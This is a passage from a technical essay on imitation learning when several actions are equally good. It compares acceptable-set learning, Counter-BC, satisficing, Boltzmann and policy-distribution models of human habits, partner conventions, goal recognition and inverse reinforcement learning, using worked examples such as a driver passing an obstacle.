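This changes if the learner finds out after each round whether its own answer was acceptable. Pour and colleagues prove that its deficit per round then shrinks towards zero. If it sees the whole acceptable set each time, its total expected deficit in this example never exceeds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 mistakes, however many rounds there are. Someone who doubts that their list of rules is complete would therefore do well to let the learner try some answers and mark them, since a record of demonstrations doesn't provide this feedback.

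### Imperfect experts and second answers

Acceptable actions are harder to find when the expert is often wrong. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) show in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that much of this difficulty disappears if the learner may give two answers and is scored only on the better one.

They consider a question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is correct. The expert gives the correct one with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$, and the learner has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the expert is right 52% of the time and the learner needs to be right at least 51% of the time. Guessing at random gives only 50%, so the learner has to find out which answer the expert gives more often. If it picks the answer that appears most often in the demonstrations, it needs about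 1,700 of them to be 95% sure of choosing correctly. This number grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does when detecting a small bias in a coin, so if the expert's edge is ten times smaller, the learner needs a hundred times as many demonstrations.

A learner that may give two answers says both $a$ and $b$, and is always right without having seen any demonstrations. It no longer has to estimate which answer is better and only has to make sure that a good one is among those it gives. With more questions and more answers it does need data, because it has to find out which possibilities to cover, but the amount grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. For $k$ answers and $N$ rules, Chakraborty and Ma show that the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case goes

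$$\text{from order}\quad \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for } k=1 \quad\text{to order}\quad \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k} + \log\frac1\delta\right) \quad\text{for } k \ge 2$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million rules, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and ignoring constants, that is about 168,000 demonstrations for one answer and 2,300 for two. Most of the gain comes with the second answer. Further answers reduce only the part that depends on the number of rules, and if the learner must match the expert under every rule on the list at once, even that benefit can disappear.

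Their algorithm first chooses the answer that satisfies the rules with the most total weight, then the answer with the most weight among the rules the first one leaves unsatisfied. In the example with four rules, it would choose B and then A, which together satisfy all four. After each demonstration, it raises the weights of rules under which only the expert did well and lowers the weights of those under which only the learner did. No rule's weight drops to zero, so one bad demonstration can't eliminate the correct rule.

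The comparison favours the learner, since the expert gets one answer and the learner gets two. It also assumes that someone or something can pick the better of the two. That is reasonable for a computer program that the user can test, or for a formal proof that a proof checker can verify. The assumption fails for a car passing an obstacle, because the car can't try both sides and keep the better result.

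### Accepting anything close to the demonstration

Engineers who train robots rarely have a list of rules. A crude substitute is to treat every action near the recorded one as acceptable. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, do this with a method called Counter-BC, which they designed for human teachers who make small errors. Around each recorded action $a$, they draw a set $C(s,a)$ of all the actions within a radius $\rho$, any of which the person might have meant. The loss is

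$$L = -\sum_{(s,a)} \; \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \tilde\pi(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the recorded action, and this is ordinary log loss. With a larger radius, the loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses any one action in the set. That leaves the policy free to choose similar actions in similar situations and so to smooth out a teacher's wobbles.

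Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each steer a robot arm with a joystick for two minutes in an air hockey game, then trained policies on samples containing between 10 and 160 seconds of play. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, the Counter-BC robots hit the puck more often on average than those trained with ordinary cloning or with either of two other methods for learning from imperfect teachers. On simulated tasks with human demonstrations, the gain over ordinary cloning was 10% for crossing an intersection, 21% for moving a can and 39% for balancing a pole. In a car racing game it was 2,370%, probably mostly because the ordinary clone did so badly. Counter-BC took about five times as long to train.

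These results show that a looser target can help with noisy teachers, but not that it helps with ties. Sagheb and Losey say that a policy trained this way would probably learn to pass an obstacle on only one side, which is acceptable if the clone only has to get past. The outcome can be worse when the options lie close together. Suppose the driver passes a narrow obstacle at −0.3 or +0.3, and the radius is 0.4, the value in most of their experiments. Driving straight ahead, at 0, is within the radius of every recorded pass, whereas going left at −0.3 is outside the radius of the passes at +0.3, so the loss is lowest for a clone that drives into the obstacle.

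Actions that are close together aren't always equally acceptable, and two good actions can be far apart with bad ones in between. Counter-BC assumes its sets of acceptable actions instead of learning them. Sagheb and Losey advise designers to reduce the radius, or to measure distance differently, when nearby actions have different meanings. To follow this advice, a designer must already know a good deal about which actions are acceptable.

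### Satisfying the demonstrator

A different approach is to judge whole runs by their results. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions satisfice, meaning they settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best. A novice landing a simulated spacecraft may be content with any landing that isn't a crash, however slow or jerky. Shah and colleagues want the learner's behaviour to be acceptable to the demonstrator, without finding out exactly what the demonstrator would accept.

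The designer lists some costs $f_1, f_2, \dots$, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. For a run $\xi$ by the learner and a demonstration $\tilde\xi$, the *subdominance* is

$$\sum_k \big[\,\alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)) + 1\,\big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the positive numbers $\alpha_k$ set the margins. The sum is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration on every cost by at least $1/\alpha_k$. Suppose both margins are 1, and a person lands 3 metres from the pad with a rotation of 2 units. A learner that lands 1 metre away with a rotation of 1 has a subdominance of 0. If it lands 1 metre away but rotates at 4, its subdominance is 3, and its better aim doesn't make up for that. When the subdominance is zero, the demonstrator should accept the learner's run however they weigh the costs against each other,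 as long as higher costs are never better.

This objective treats two actions as equally good if they differ only in ways the listed costs don't measure. When clearance and travel time are the only costs, a pass on the right is as good as a pass on the left with the same clearance and time. But the designer has to choose the costs, and leaving one out can make an unacceptable run look acceptable. Shah and colleagues also tried learning the costs from examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

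They compared their method with behaviour cloning on five simulated tasks and on the spacecraft task with human players. For each simulated task, a program that was far from expert provided 100 demonstrations. The online version practises in the simulator, which gives it a large advantage over cloning. The offline version learns only from the demonstrations and the list of costs. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

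| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Offline version | Online version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 116 | 70 | 200 | 198 |
| Spacecraft landing | 113 | 164 | 268 | 268 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 671 | 570 | 1,470 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,283 | 1,626 | 1,591 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 526 | 1,461 | 1,688 |
| Spacecraft landing, human players | 173 | −75 | −25 | 193 |

Even without practice, the method beat cloning on every task except the hopping robot. With human players, only the online version did better than the people it learned from, and the margin was small compared with how much their scores varied. The three other variants that Shah and colleagues tested on the human data scored between −487 and 6.

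They also measured acceptability directly, by dividing how often a learner's run was guaranteed to satisfy a demonstrator by how often one demonstration would satisfy whoever gave another. A ratio above 1 means the learner did better than a randomly chosen demonstration. The online version's ratio was between 1.03 and 2.64 on the five tasks with the program's demonstrations. Behaviour cloning's was 0.19 on the pole task and zero on three others, but 8.73 on the walking robot, the best of any method there. Cloning's task score on the walking robot was still less than a third of the online version's, so a high rate of acceptability didn't always go with a high task score.

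### The objection that these clones don't choose as people do

None of these methods tries to reproduce how often people take each option, and Joshi and colleagues' algorithm discards that information entirely. Suppose it is given three rules for the obstacle, {left}, {right} and {left, right}, and the record of seven lefts and three rights. One pass on each side is enough to eliminate the first two rules. The learner then gives left and right equal weight and takes whichever its program lists first. It might go right every time, although the driver did so only three times in ten, and it would do the same after 999 lefts and one right.

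Joshi and colleagues reply that many tasks don't require copying the proportions. Someone who wants to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs one correct solution to each problem, in any style. They quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step." They also cite work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which suggests that matching the distribution of the training data can conflict with being accurate. Even when people disagree about a question, Joshi and colleagues think a language model should give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty, instead of giving each answer as often as some group of people does.

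Learning which actions are acceptable works well for mathematics problems, computer programs and most robot tasks, where any correct result will do. It doesn't help with building a traffic simulation or a model of how a particular person decides, and a different choice of reward wouldn't change that. Value is an average of rewards, so some single action always has at least as high a value as any mixture. A reward of this kind can make a 70:30 split between left and right as good as always going left, but it can't make the split better than always taking the better of the two actions.

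## Third view: model each person's way of breaking ties

Suppose again that Ann, who always keeps left, made seven of the ten passes, and Ben, who always keeps right, made the other three. A clone trained on the pooled record gives each of them a 70% chance of going left next time. The acceptable set, {left, right}, gives no prediction for either. Anyone who had watched both drivers would expect Ann to go left and Ben to go right.

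The third view holds that people normally break ties in their own ways, because they have habits, favourite positions and understandings with each other. A system meant to choose as a particular person would must therefore learn how that person breaks ties. A system that only has to work alongside the person may need to learn this too.

Chess players, for example, are recognisable from their moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) compared the games of 16 leading 20th-century players on a scale from 0, for identical distributions of moves, to 1. Two samples of one player's games differed by at most 0.069, and samples from two different players differed by at least 0.101. Ties explain only part of this, since the players also came from different eras and learned different opening theory. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite players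 from their games against opponents outside the group. Assigning each model to its own player fitted the openings they actually played against each other better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments.

### The Boltzmann model

When roboticists need a model of human choice and have little human data, they usually turn to the *Boltzmann model*, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its reward:

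$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta r(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that the Boltzmann model ignores a person's past choices. Suppose a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, so the model gives A a probability of 27%, B 72% and C 1%. The person then takes A four days in a row, which had only about one chance in 200 under the model. The model still gives B a probability of 72% on the fifth day, and would do the same after 400 days of A, because the formula uses only the rewards, which have not changed.

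A modeller could raise the reward of route A until the prediction fits the walker's choices. But that assumes the walker prefers A, when taking it may only be a habit.

At an exact tie, the exponentials are equal and cancel, so the model predicts an even split whatever $\beta$ is. It gives Ann a 50% chance of going left whether she has already gone left seven times or 700. It also gives ten lefts in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024, although this is normal for Ann.

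The even split can still correctly describe a crowd in which half the drivers always keep left and half always keep right. But it is wrong to treat each choice by the same driver as a new draw from that split.

### Counting the same route twice

The Boltzmann model can also mispredict how a crowd splits between routes. Suppose there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on each side. The model assigns each a probability of 1/2. If a modeller adds a second route on the right, half a metre further out and just as good, each of the three routes gets 1/3. The predicted share of people who pass on the right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though nothing about the people or the obstacle has changed.

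This follows from an assumption called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) combines this with standard consistency conditions on preferences and a monotonicity condition (roughly, that better options are likelier), and shows that only the Boltzmann model satisfies them all. Anyone who rejects the 2/3 therefore has to give up one of these assumptions, and independence is the obvious candidate. In the paper's language-model example, paraphrases of a single response take about 91% of the probability, leaving 9% for the one response that is different. Ten equally good paraphrases against one alternative would produce that split.

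The problem is worse for choices of movement than for choices from a list of products or sentences. A car can pass an obstacle along infinitely many slightly different paths, so the number of "options" on each side depends on how the modeller groups those paths.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct the count by dividing each path's weight by the number of paths that resemble it:

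$$P(\xi) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s\big(\phi(\xi), \phi(\bar\xi)\big)\, d\bar\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, $R(\xi)$ is its reward and $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of its features, such as its distance from the obstacle. The function $s$ measures how similar two paths are, and the integral adds up the similarity between $\xi$ and every available path, including $\xi$ itself.

In their illustration, one path goes left and three nearly identical ones go right, all with the same reward. The Boltzmann model gives each path a probability of 1/4. To apply the correction, let $s$ be 1 for near-copies and 0 otherwise. The left path resembles only itself, so its weight is 1. Each right path resembles three paths, including itself, so its weight is 1/3. The weights add up to 2, so the probabilities are 1/2 for the left path and 1/6 for each right one.

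A user study in *LESS is More* compared both models with people's choices in a control trial and an experimental trial. The corrected model matched how often people took each path more closely than the Boltzmann model did. People therefore seem to treat similar paths at least partly as a single option.

The correction also matters when a robot uses the model to infer from a person's movements what they want. In simulations, inferences were better with whichever model had generated the choices, so the correction helps only if people do group similar paths. Bobu and colleagues also report that inference with the corrected model was more robust.

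The result depends on which features the designer chooses. Suppose the features include only clearance and travel time, and a left pass and two right passes are alike in both. All three then count as copies of one another and their weights shrink by the same factor, so the right side again gets 2/3 of the probability. To prevent this, the designer has to know in advance that the side of the obstacle distinguishes one path from another.

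Economists have an older remedy, the *nested logit*, in which the modeller sorts similar options into groups. With equal rewards, a group of $n$ copies gets a weight of $n^{\lambda}$ instead of $n$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the Boltzmann model, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the group counts as a single option. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the two right-hand routes together get 59% of the probability.

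Either remedy can bring the prediction back towards an even split between left and right. But that split is still wrong for Ann, and with either remedy the model would make the same error at her next pass.

### A probability for each habit

Laidlaw and Dragan change what the person is supposed to be choosing. In their *Boltzmann policy distribution*, the exponential formula applies to whole policies instead of single actions or journeys:

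$$p(\pi) \;\propto\; e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. "Always take A" is one policy, "always take B" is another, and "take A on two days in three" is a third. Before seeing anyone walk to work, the model favours policies that mostly use B. Each observed choice then raises the probability of the policies under which it was likely, by Bayes' rule. Four days of A are very unlikely under "always B" and certain under "always A", which earns only a little less. After those four days, the model predicts A for the fifth day with a probability of 73%.

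Let $q$ be the long-run share of passes on which a driver goes left. At an exact tie, every value of $q$ earns the same reward, so $e^{\beta J}$ is constant and doesn't affect the prediction. The prediction then depends only on the *prior*, which is how common each value of $q$ is among drivers before anyone has watched this one. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution with density proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\alpha-1}$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, so strong habits one way or the other are common. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about 41% of drivers go the same way at least nine times in ten.

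Seeing a left multiplies the density by $q$, and seeing a right multiplies it by $1-q$. After $n_L$ lefts and $n_R$ rights, the probability that the next pass is on the left is

$$\frac{\alpha + n_L}{2\alpha + n_L + n_R}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 0.50 before any passes, 0.75 after one pass on the left, and $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$ after two. The table compares it with the Boltzmann model and with a plain tally of the same driver's passes.

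| Passes seen from this driver | Boltzmann model | Plain tally | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | no prediction | 50% |
| One left | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Two lefts | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Seven lefts (Ann) | 50% | 100% | 94% |
| Three rights (Ben) | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| Seven lefts, three rights | 50% | 70% | 68% |

With this update, the predicted probability moves quickly toward a consistent driver's usual side but never reaches 1, so it avoids the over-replication of a clone that gives probability 1 to whatever it has seen. The earlier fix for the generative policy, which added 50 imaginary passes on each side, is the same formula with $\alpha = 50$. That value is appropriate if we are nearly sure that drivers pick either side with equal probability, and $\alpha = 0.5$ is better if we expect them to have habits.

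Allowing for habits makes predictions only a little worse when a driver has none. The model with $\alpha = 0.5$ assigns a probability of 18% to a driver going left ten times running, about 180 times as much as the coin-tossing model does. If a driver instead goes left five times and right five times, it assigns that exact sequence about a quarter of the coin-tossing model's probability.

A clone built this way can also keep choosing the same side, because it draws one value of $q$ and keeps it for the whole drive instead of using the average at every fork. If the same habit applies to four forks in a row, a clone with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no record of the driver takes the same side at all four 55% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a clone that tosses a fair coin at each fork.

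This simple version counts lefts and rights but ignores their order, so it can't distinguish a driver who strictly alternates from one who tosses a coin. It also fails for people who switch on purpose to spread a risk, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did. After a run of lefts, they are more likely to go right, but the formula predicts another left. To model such people, the policy must also depend on the previous choice.

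### Learning the habits of a whole game

A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network $f(s, z)$ that takes a situation and a hidden code $z$ and returns a probability for each action. Each value of $z$ stands for one complete way of behaving. To model a random person, they draw $z$ at random and hold it fixed so that the person behaves consistently.

Laidlaw and Dragan train the network without any human data, using only a simulator and the reward. They train it both to produce policies that earn a high reward and to produce a wide variety of policies. To measure variety, a second network compares these policies with random ones from a *base distribution*, which plays the role of the Beta prior. With $\alpha = 0.2$, most base policies nearly always repeat the same action whenever they face the same situation.

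The first test used a small grid where a walker goes round an obstacle to an apple tree and carries apples back to a basket. After training, one of the code's two numbers controlled the direction on the way out and the other the direction on the way back, though nobody had assigned them those meanings. From a few observed steps, the model could predict which way the walker would go round next time. It predicted simulated walkers better than the Boltzmann model did, and the advantage was largest for the most consistent walkers. It did better even on walkers who picked a direction at random each time, because the Boltzmann model still assigned some probability to their turning round halfway.

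The harder test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen to cook and deliver soup. Micah Carroll and colleagues had recorded pairs of people playing it. At each moment of a game, a model had to predict a player's next action from everything that player had done so far. The policy distribution started each game with no human data and had less than three minutes of play to adapt. The baseline was an ordinary clone trained on a separate set of human games.

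In all three kitchens that Laidlaw and Dragan used, the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than random guessing. The policy distribution came close to the clone's accuracy. For the version that worked best, Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from the distribution, let each play a game, and trained a transformer on those games to predict the next action from the previous ones. This version didn't compute the code explicitly, but in effect the transformer learned to recognise habits from simulated players with many different ones.

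Most of the human actions in these games were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting it. A version whose prior contained no information about the reward scored close to the clone on all the actions, mostly by predicting "stay", but did poorly when the "stay" actions were removed. The Boltzmann model improved when they were removed, though it remained behind both the clone and the policy distribution. The policy distribution was slightly less accurate than the clone on the remaining actions, so its closeness to the clone on the full data is partly due to the easy "stay" cases.

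Two comparisons support the idea that the model captures players' habits. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which assumes less consistent players, made predictions worse in every kitchen. A randomly initialised network that cloned the player's actions as they came in, also with no earlier human data, generally did worse than the model. It learned from the same record of the player but had no prior over sensible habits.

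Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners on each model and paired them with a simulated human, itself a clone of held-out human play. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. However, partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as partners that couldn't. The gain therefore seems to come from practising with many different kinds of player, and the experiment does not show that adapting to the individual helped. (Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are simply hard to train.)

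### Separating the rules of a task from a partner's conventions

When two people work together, part of what each has learned belongs to the task and part to the partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, build that division into the policy. One network, the task module, gives a probability $g(a \mid s)$ to each action. A separate module for each partner $i$ gives another, $g_i(a \mid z)$, where $z$ is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on. The policy multiplies the two and rescales:

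$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g(a \mid s)\, g_i(a \mid z)$$

On the narrow road, two oncoming drivers are safe only if both keep to the same side. The task module might give left 0.49, right 0.49 and the middle 0.02. After some meetings with Ann, her module might give left 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. Multiplying the two modules' probabilities and rescaling gives left about 95%, right 5% and the middle 0.2%. A stranger's module is still flat, so the policy gives left and right equal probability but already makes the middle unlikely.

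Many pairs of modules could produce the same product, so the task module could contain more than the task. To discourage this, Shih and colleagues add a penalty that pulls $g(a \mid s)$ towards the average of the policies for all the partners. If every partner requires the same action, the average is concentrated on that action, which is then treated as a rule of the task. If different partners require different actions, the average is spread out, and the partner modules have to represent the choice each person has settled on.

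A study with 23 pairs of people tested whether such arrangements carry over to a new task. The two partners sat in separate rooms and scored a point only if both picked the same good option. They generally had no trouble when there was one good option, but matched less often on the first try when there were two. After five tries at each of three such problems, they moved straight to a new task. One new problem had the same two good options as an earlier one, and another had a different two. The pairs matched much more often on the familiar options, on the first try and without talking.

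The two-module policy adapted to new partners better than the alternatives did, both in a larger version of this game and in a task of placing coloured blocks. It also coordinated better with old partners on a new task. However, most of the partners were programs, and those used to test the move to a new task were designed to keep their conventions. One test used partners built from the human pairs' choices, with similar results.

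Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about the partner's choices in others. A model would then have to learn Ann's habit at one obstacle again at the next. The exact formula for the policy distribution has the same limitation when ties are separate and the base distribution treats each situation independently. A habit carries over only if the model treats the two obstacles as the same kind of situation, which a network may do if they look alike.

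### When a habit reveals the goal

Someone who cares only about getting the task done would find an example from *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) harder to dismiss than the earlier points. A person leaves home for either the grocery, to the north-east, or the workplace, to the south-east. Going north first or east first takes the same time to reach the grocery, but this person nearly always goes north first because that way leads through a park. Today the person sets off east.

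To an observer who knows only which routes are good, east fits both destinations equally well. An observer who knows the habit infers that the person is probably going to work. Suppose that both destinations are equally likely beforehand, that the person starts east on 5% of trips to the grocery and on 50% of trips to work. Then the probability of work, given a start to the east, is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 0.91$$

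Without the habit, it would be 0.5. To help by fetching a shopping bag or a briefcase, a robot would need a model of how this person chooses between equally long walks.

GRAIL trains one cloned policy for each possible goal, using earlier trips to that goal. It then compares the start of a new trip with what each clone would have done and picks the goal whose clone fits best. Elhadad and colleagues tested it on a grid with two goals, where a program always took its favourite among equally short routes. GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of each route. A method that had learned good routes to each goal by trial and error, without seeing the program's habits, did no better than guessing between the two goals. It scored between about 0.3 and 0.5 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect.

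The perfect score came from ten artificial trips per goal with a perfectly regular habit, so it shows that the information is there but is little evidence of how much of it real people's routes contain. Learning habits can also be a disadvantage. When the program took ordinary shortest paths, the trial-and-error method beat the version of GRAIL that uses behaviour cloning in all nine combinations of number of goals and amount of route observed. With six goals and 30% of the route visible, it scored 0.87 to GRAIL's 0.79. GRAIL also needs a complete list of possible goals. If the list contains only the grocery and work, GRAIL will choose one of them even when the person is going to the dentist.

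### What the model has to know beforehand

The policy distribution needs so little human data because it starts from the reward. In Overcooked, the reward is clear, since the players want to deliver soup. Elsewhere, someone has to write it down or infer it. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest inferring it from a small amount of behaviour, perhaps in other settings, using a simple family of rewards. They warn that with a very flexible family, the method would become imitation learning again and lose its advantage. The method also assumes that people are nearly optimal, so the prior may not cover a person with a habit that greatly reduces their reward.

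In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) present ROTE, a method that doesn't use a reward. ROTE uses a language model to write many short programs that could explain what a person has done so far, such as "walk clockwise round the edge". Each program predicts one action at a time. If the person takes that action, ROTE multiplies the program's score by $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for slips. Otherwise, it multiplies the score by $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of other actions. It then predicts the next action by a vote weighted by the programs' scores.

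With three actions (left, right and straight on) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, seeing someone pass on the left twice makes "always keep left" 324 times as probable as "always keep right", if the two rules were equally probable beforehand. The estimate shifts faster than with the Beta prior because ROTE's programs represent only fixed rules with few slips, and no weaker preferences in between.

Given 20 steps of a person's behaviour, ROTE predicted the next steps better than cloning did and about as well as other people could. But the ten people were acting out routines the researchers had given them, such as patrolling a grid, so this did not test how well ROTE predicts people's own habits. Human observers were also much better than ROTE at anticipating some routines, including the clockwise patrol.

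Without a reward or a program, a personal model needs data from the person it models, and most people supply little. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier chess models that learned one person's style became more accurate only with about 5,000 games by that person. Playing that many games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, a popular chess site, have done so.

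Tang and colleagues got a comparable gain from 20 games. They first trained a model on a varied set of *prototype* players with long records, giving each one a list of numbers that describes their play. For a new player, the system starts with the numbers of the most similar prototype and adjusts them to fit the 20 games. Accuracy at predicting the player's moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. That is a small improvement, and personal training added only half a percentage point for the 16 players in Sogliuzzo and colleagues' study. Most of what a model can predict about a chess move seems to come from the position and the player's general strength.

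The prototypes do the same job as the Beta prior: they supply a range of plausible habits, so a few observations are enough to choose among them. A designer can estimate the prior for the obstacle in the same way, from many drivers with very short records. If drivers' habits follow a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$ on both sides, the chance that two passes by one driver are on the same side is

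$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{2\alpha + 1}$$

If 75% of drivers with two recorded passes took the same side both times, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If only half did, the drivers behave as if they chose at random on each pass, and there are no personal habits to learn. The designer needs to know which passes belong to the same driver, but not who the driver is.

Predicting Ann herself requires a record of her behaviour, and the same record that helps a car make room for her could help a stranger work out where she is going. Elhadad and colleagues warn that people could use goal recognition for surveillance or manipulation. They call for systems to keep as little behavioural data as possible and to let people contest what a system infers about them.

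## Can indifference be told from preference by watching choices?

Ann has kept left at every obstacle so far. She may prefer the left, or she may have no preference and keep left out of habit. The second view requires this information, because a clone that learns acceptable actions should pass on the right only if the right is acceptable too. The third view does not need it to predict Ann's next pass, but its prediction may fail when conditions change. If roadworks make the left-hand route slightly longer, a driver with only a habit has a reason to switch, while one who prefers the left may put up with the extra distance.

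A single observed choice is consistent with both indifference and preference. If Ann goes left and has made no mistake, we can conclude only that left was at least as good as right.

### The option taken and the options that would have done

In economics, a *choice function* gives the one option a person takes from each menu. A *choice correspondence* gives every option the person would have been content to take, so it is the same as the acceptable set. Demonstrations show the choice function, but the second view requires the correspondence.

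Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, uses a pizzeria to show why the difference between indifference and preference matters. The only pizza maker on an island wants to cut the menu from three pizzas to one. Half the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese equally and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Four-cheese is therefore among everyone's favourites. But if 40% of islanders happen to order vegetarian, 30% ham and 30% four-cheese, going by orders would mean keeping vegetarian, which half the islanders like least.

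A person's choices sometimes suggest indifference. Suppose someone takes $x$ from a menu of $x$, $y$ and $z$, but $y$ from a menu of $x$ and $y$. If every pick shows a strict preference, these two picks contradict each other. If a pick only shows that nothing else on the menu was better, then $x$ and $y$ are tied and there is no contradiction. In one part of Bouacida's experiment, 51 people had to take exactly one task from each of 11 menus. A consistent ranking without ties fitted 57% of them, and allowing ties raised that to 80%. This evidence appears only if a person's picks vary, because someone who always breaks a tie the same way makes the same choices as someone with a strict preference.

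### A reward of zero everywhere

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an expert's behaviour and works back to the reward that the expert was pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. For Ann's single decision, the only conditions are

$$r(\text{left}) \ge r(\text{right}), \qquad r(\text{left}) \ge r(\text{crash})$$

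A reward of zero for everything meets both conditions, because every action is then optimal, including the crash. The same happens when actions have later consequences. Let $R$ list the reward of each situation, and let $P_*$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the expert's action and under some other action $a$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 for later rewards, the conditions become

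$$(P_* - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1}R$ is the value of following the expert from each situation onwards. The inequality therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If $R=0$, the inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$, which holds whatever the expert did.

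Ng and Russell's remedy is to pick the reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) add a cap on the reward, because the gap could otherwise grow without limit, and an optional penalty that keeps most rewards at zero. If Ann's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the widest gap comes from giving 1 to passing on the left and 0 to both passing on the right and crashing. This rules out the zero reward, but only by assuming that Ann had a strong reason to go left, and it makes passing on the right look as bad as crashing.

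Seeing the expert pass on both sides helps if the expert never makes mistakes. One pass on each side then implies $r(\text{left}) = r(\text{right})$, and choosing the rewards with the widest gap between passing and crashing gives both sides 1 and the crash 0, which is correct. But if the right-hand pass was a mistake, we would wrongly infer that the two sides are equally good.

Another solution is to assume that people choose according to the Boltzmann model or a relative of it. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward can't account for just any behaviour under an assumption of this kind. In a single decision, it would predict that people take every option equally often, crashes included. The frequencies then determine the difference in reward:

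$$r(\text{left}) - r(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})}$$

For a driver who goes left 70% of the time, the difference is $0.85/\beta$. For Ann, who always goes left, it is infinite, so the formula treats her habit as an unlimited preference.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner change the environment instead of assuming more about how the expert chooses. If an experimenter can freely decide what each action leads to, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. For example, an experimenter might lengthen Ann's left-hand route and see whether she changes sides.

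### What four kinds of driver would do

Someone who can set up choices as well as watch them can run several tests. The table shows how four people who all went left today would ideally respond.

| Why the person went left | Same choice many times | Small bonus for going right | Asked to name every acceptable side | Allowed to put off choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, picks at random | switches often | goes right | names both | picks anyway |
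| Indifferent, with a habit | keeps left | goes right if the bonus outweighs the habit | names both | picks anyway |
| Slightly prefers left | keeps left | goes right if the bonus outweighs the preference | names left | picks left |
| Unable to compare the sides | may switch or not | may ignore the bonus | may name both | may wait |

A habit and a slight preference produce the same behaviour in the first two tests, and only asking for all the acceptable options distinguishes them.

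### Repeating the choice

If an indifferent driver picks a side independently each time with equal odds, the probability that six passes are all on the same side is 1/32, because each of the last five has to match the first. A driver with a firm preference always takes the same side. So if we initially thought indifference and preference equally likely, six identical passes would cut the probability of indifference from 50% to 3%.

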